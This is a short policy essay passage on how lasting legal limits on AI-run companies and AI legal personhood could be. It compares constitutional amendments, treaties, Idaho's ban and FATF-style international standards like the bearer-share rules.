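An amendment to the US Constitution would last longest, but it would be hard to pass. The states ratified the most recent one in 1992, 203 years after Congress proposed it. An amendment would also write today's ideas about AI into a text that would be hard to change if people later decided that some AI systems deserved protection. Treaties can be easy to leave. In 2019 the United States withdrew from its 1987 treaty with Moscow on medium-range missiles without a Senate vote.

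International standards without a treaty have a better record in company law. Bearer shares belonged to whoever held the paper certificate, so no register showed who owned the company. Britain abolished them in 2015, and in 2022 the Financial Action Task Force required countries to stop companies from issuing new ones. Governments mostly comply because the task force publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries as risky. Argentina was on that list until 2014. A standard that every company must have a human owner or governor with power over its software would put pressure on Argentina even if Milei disagreed with it.

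The United States would be the main obstacle to such a standard. The US government would have to resume collecting the names of American companies' owners before it could credibly ask Argentina for more.

How long a ban lasts also depends on what it forbids. Idaho can keep its ban indefinitely because nobody makes money from software that is itself a legal person. A law requiring a capable human in every AI-run company would cost the companies' owners money every year, and they would keep lobbying against it. Such a law would need the protection of a federal statute or an international standard, but neither Congress nor the task force has adopted one so far.
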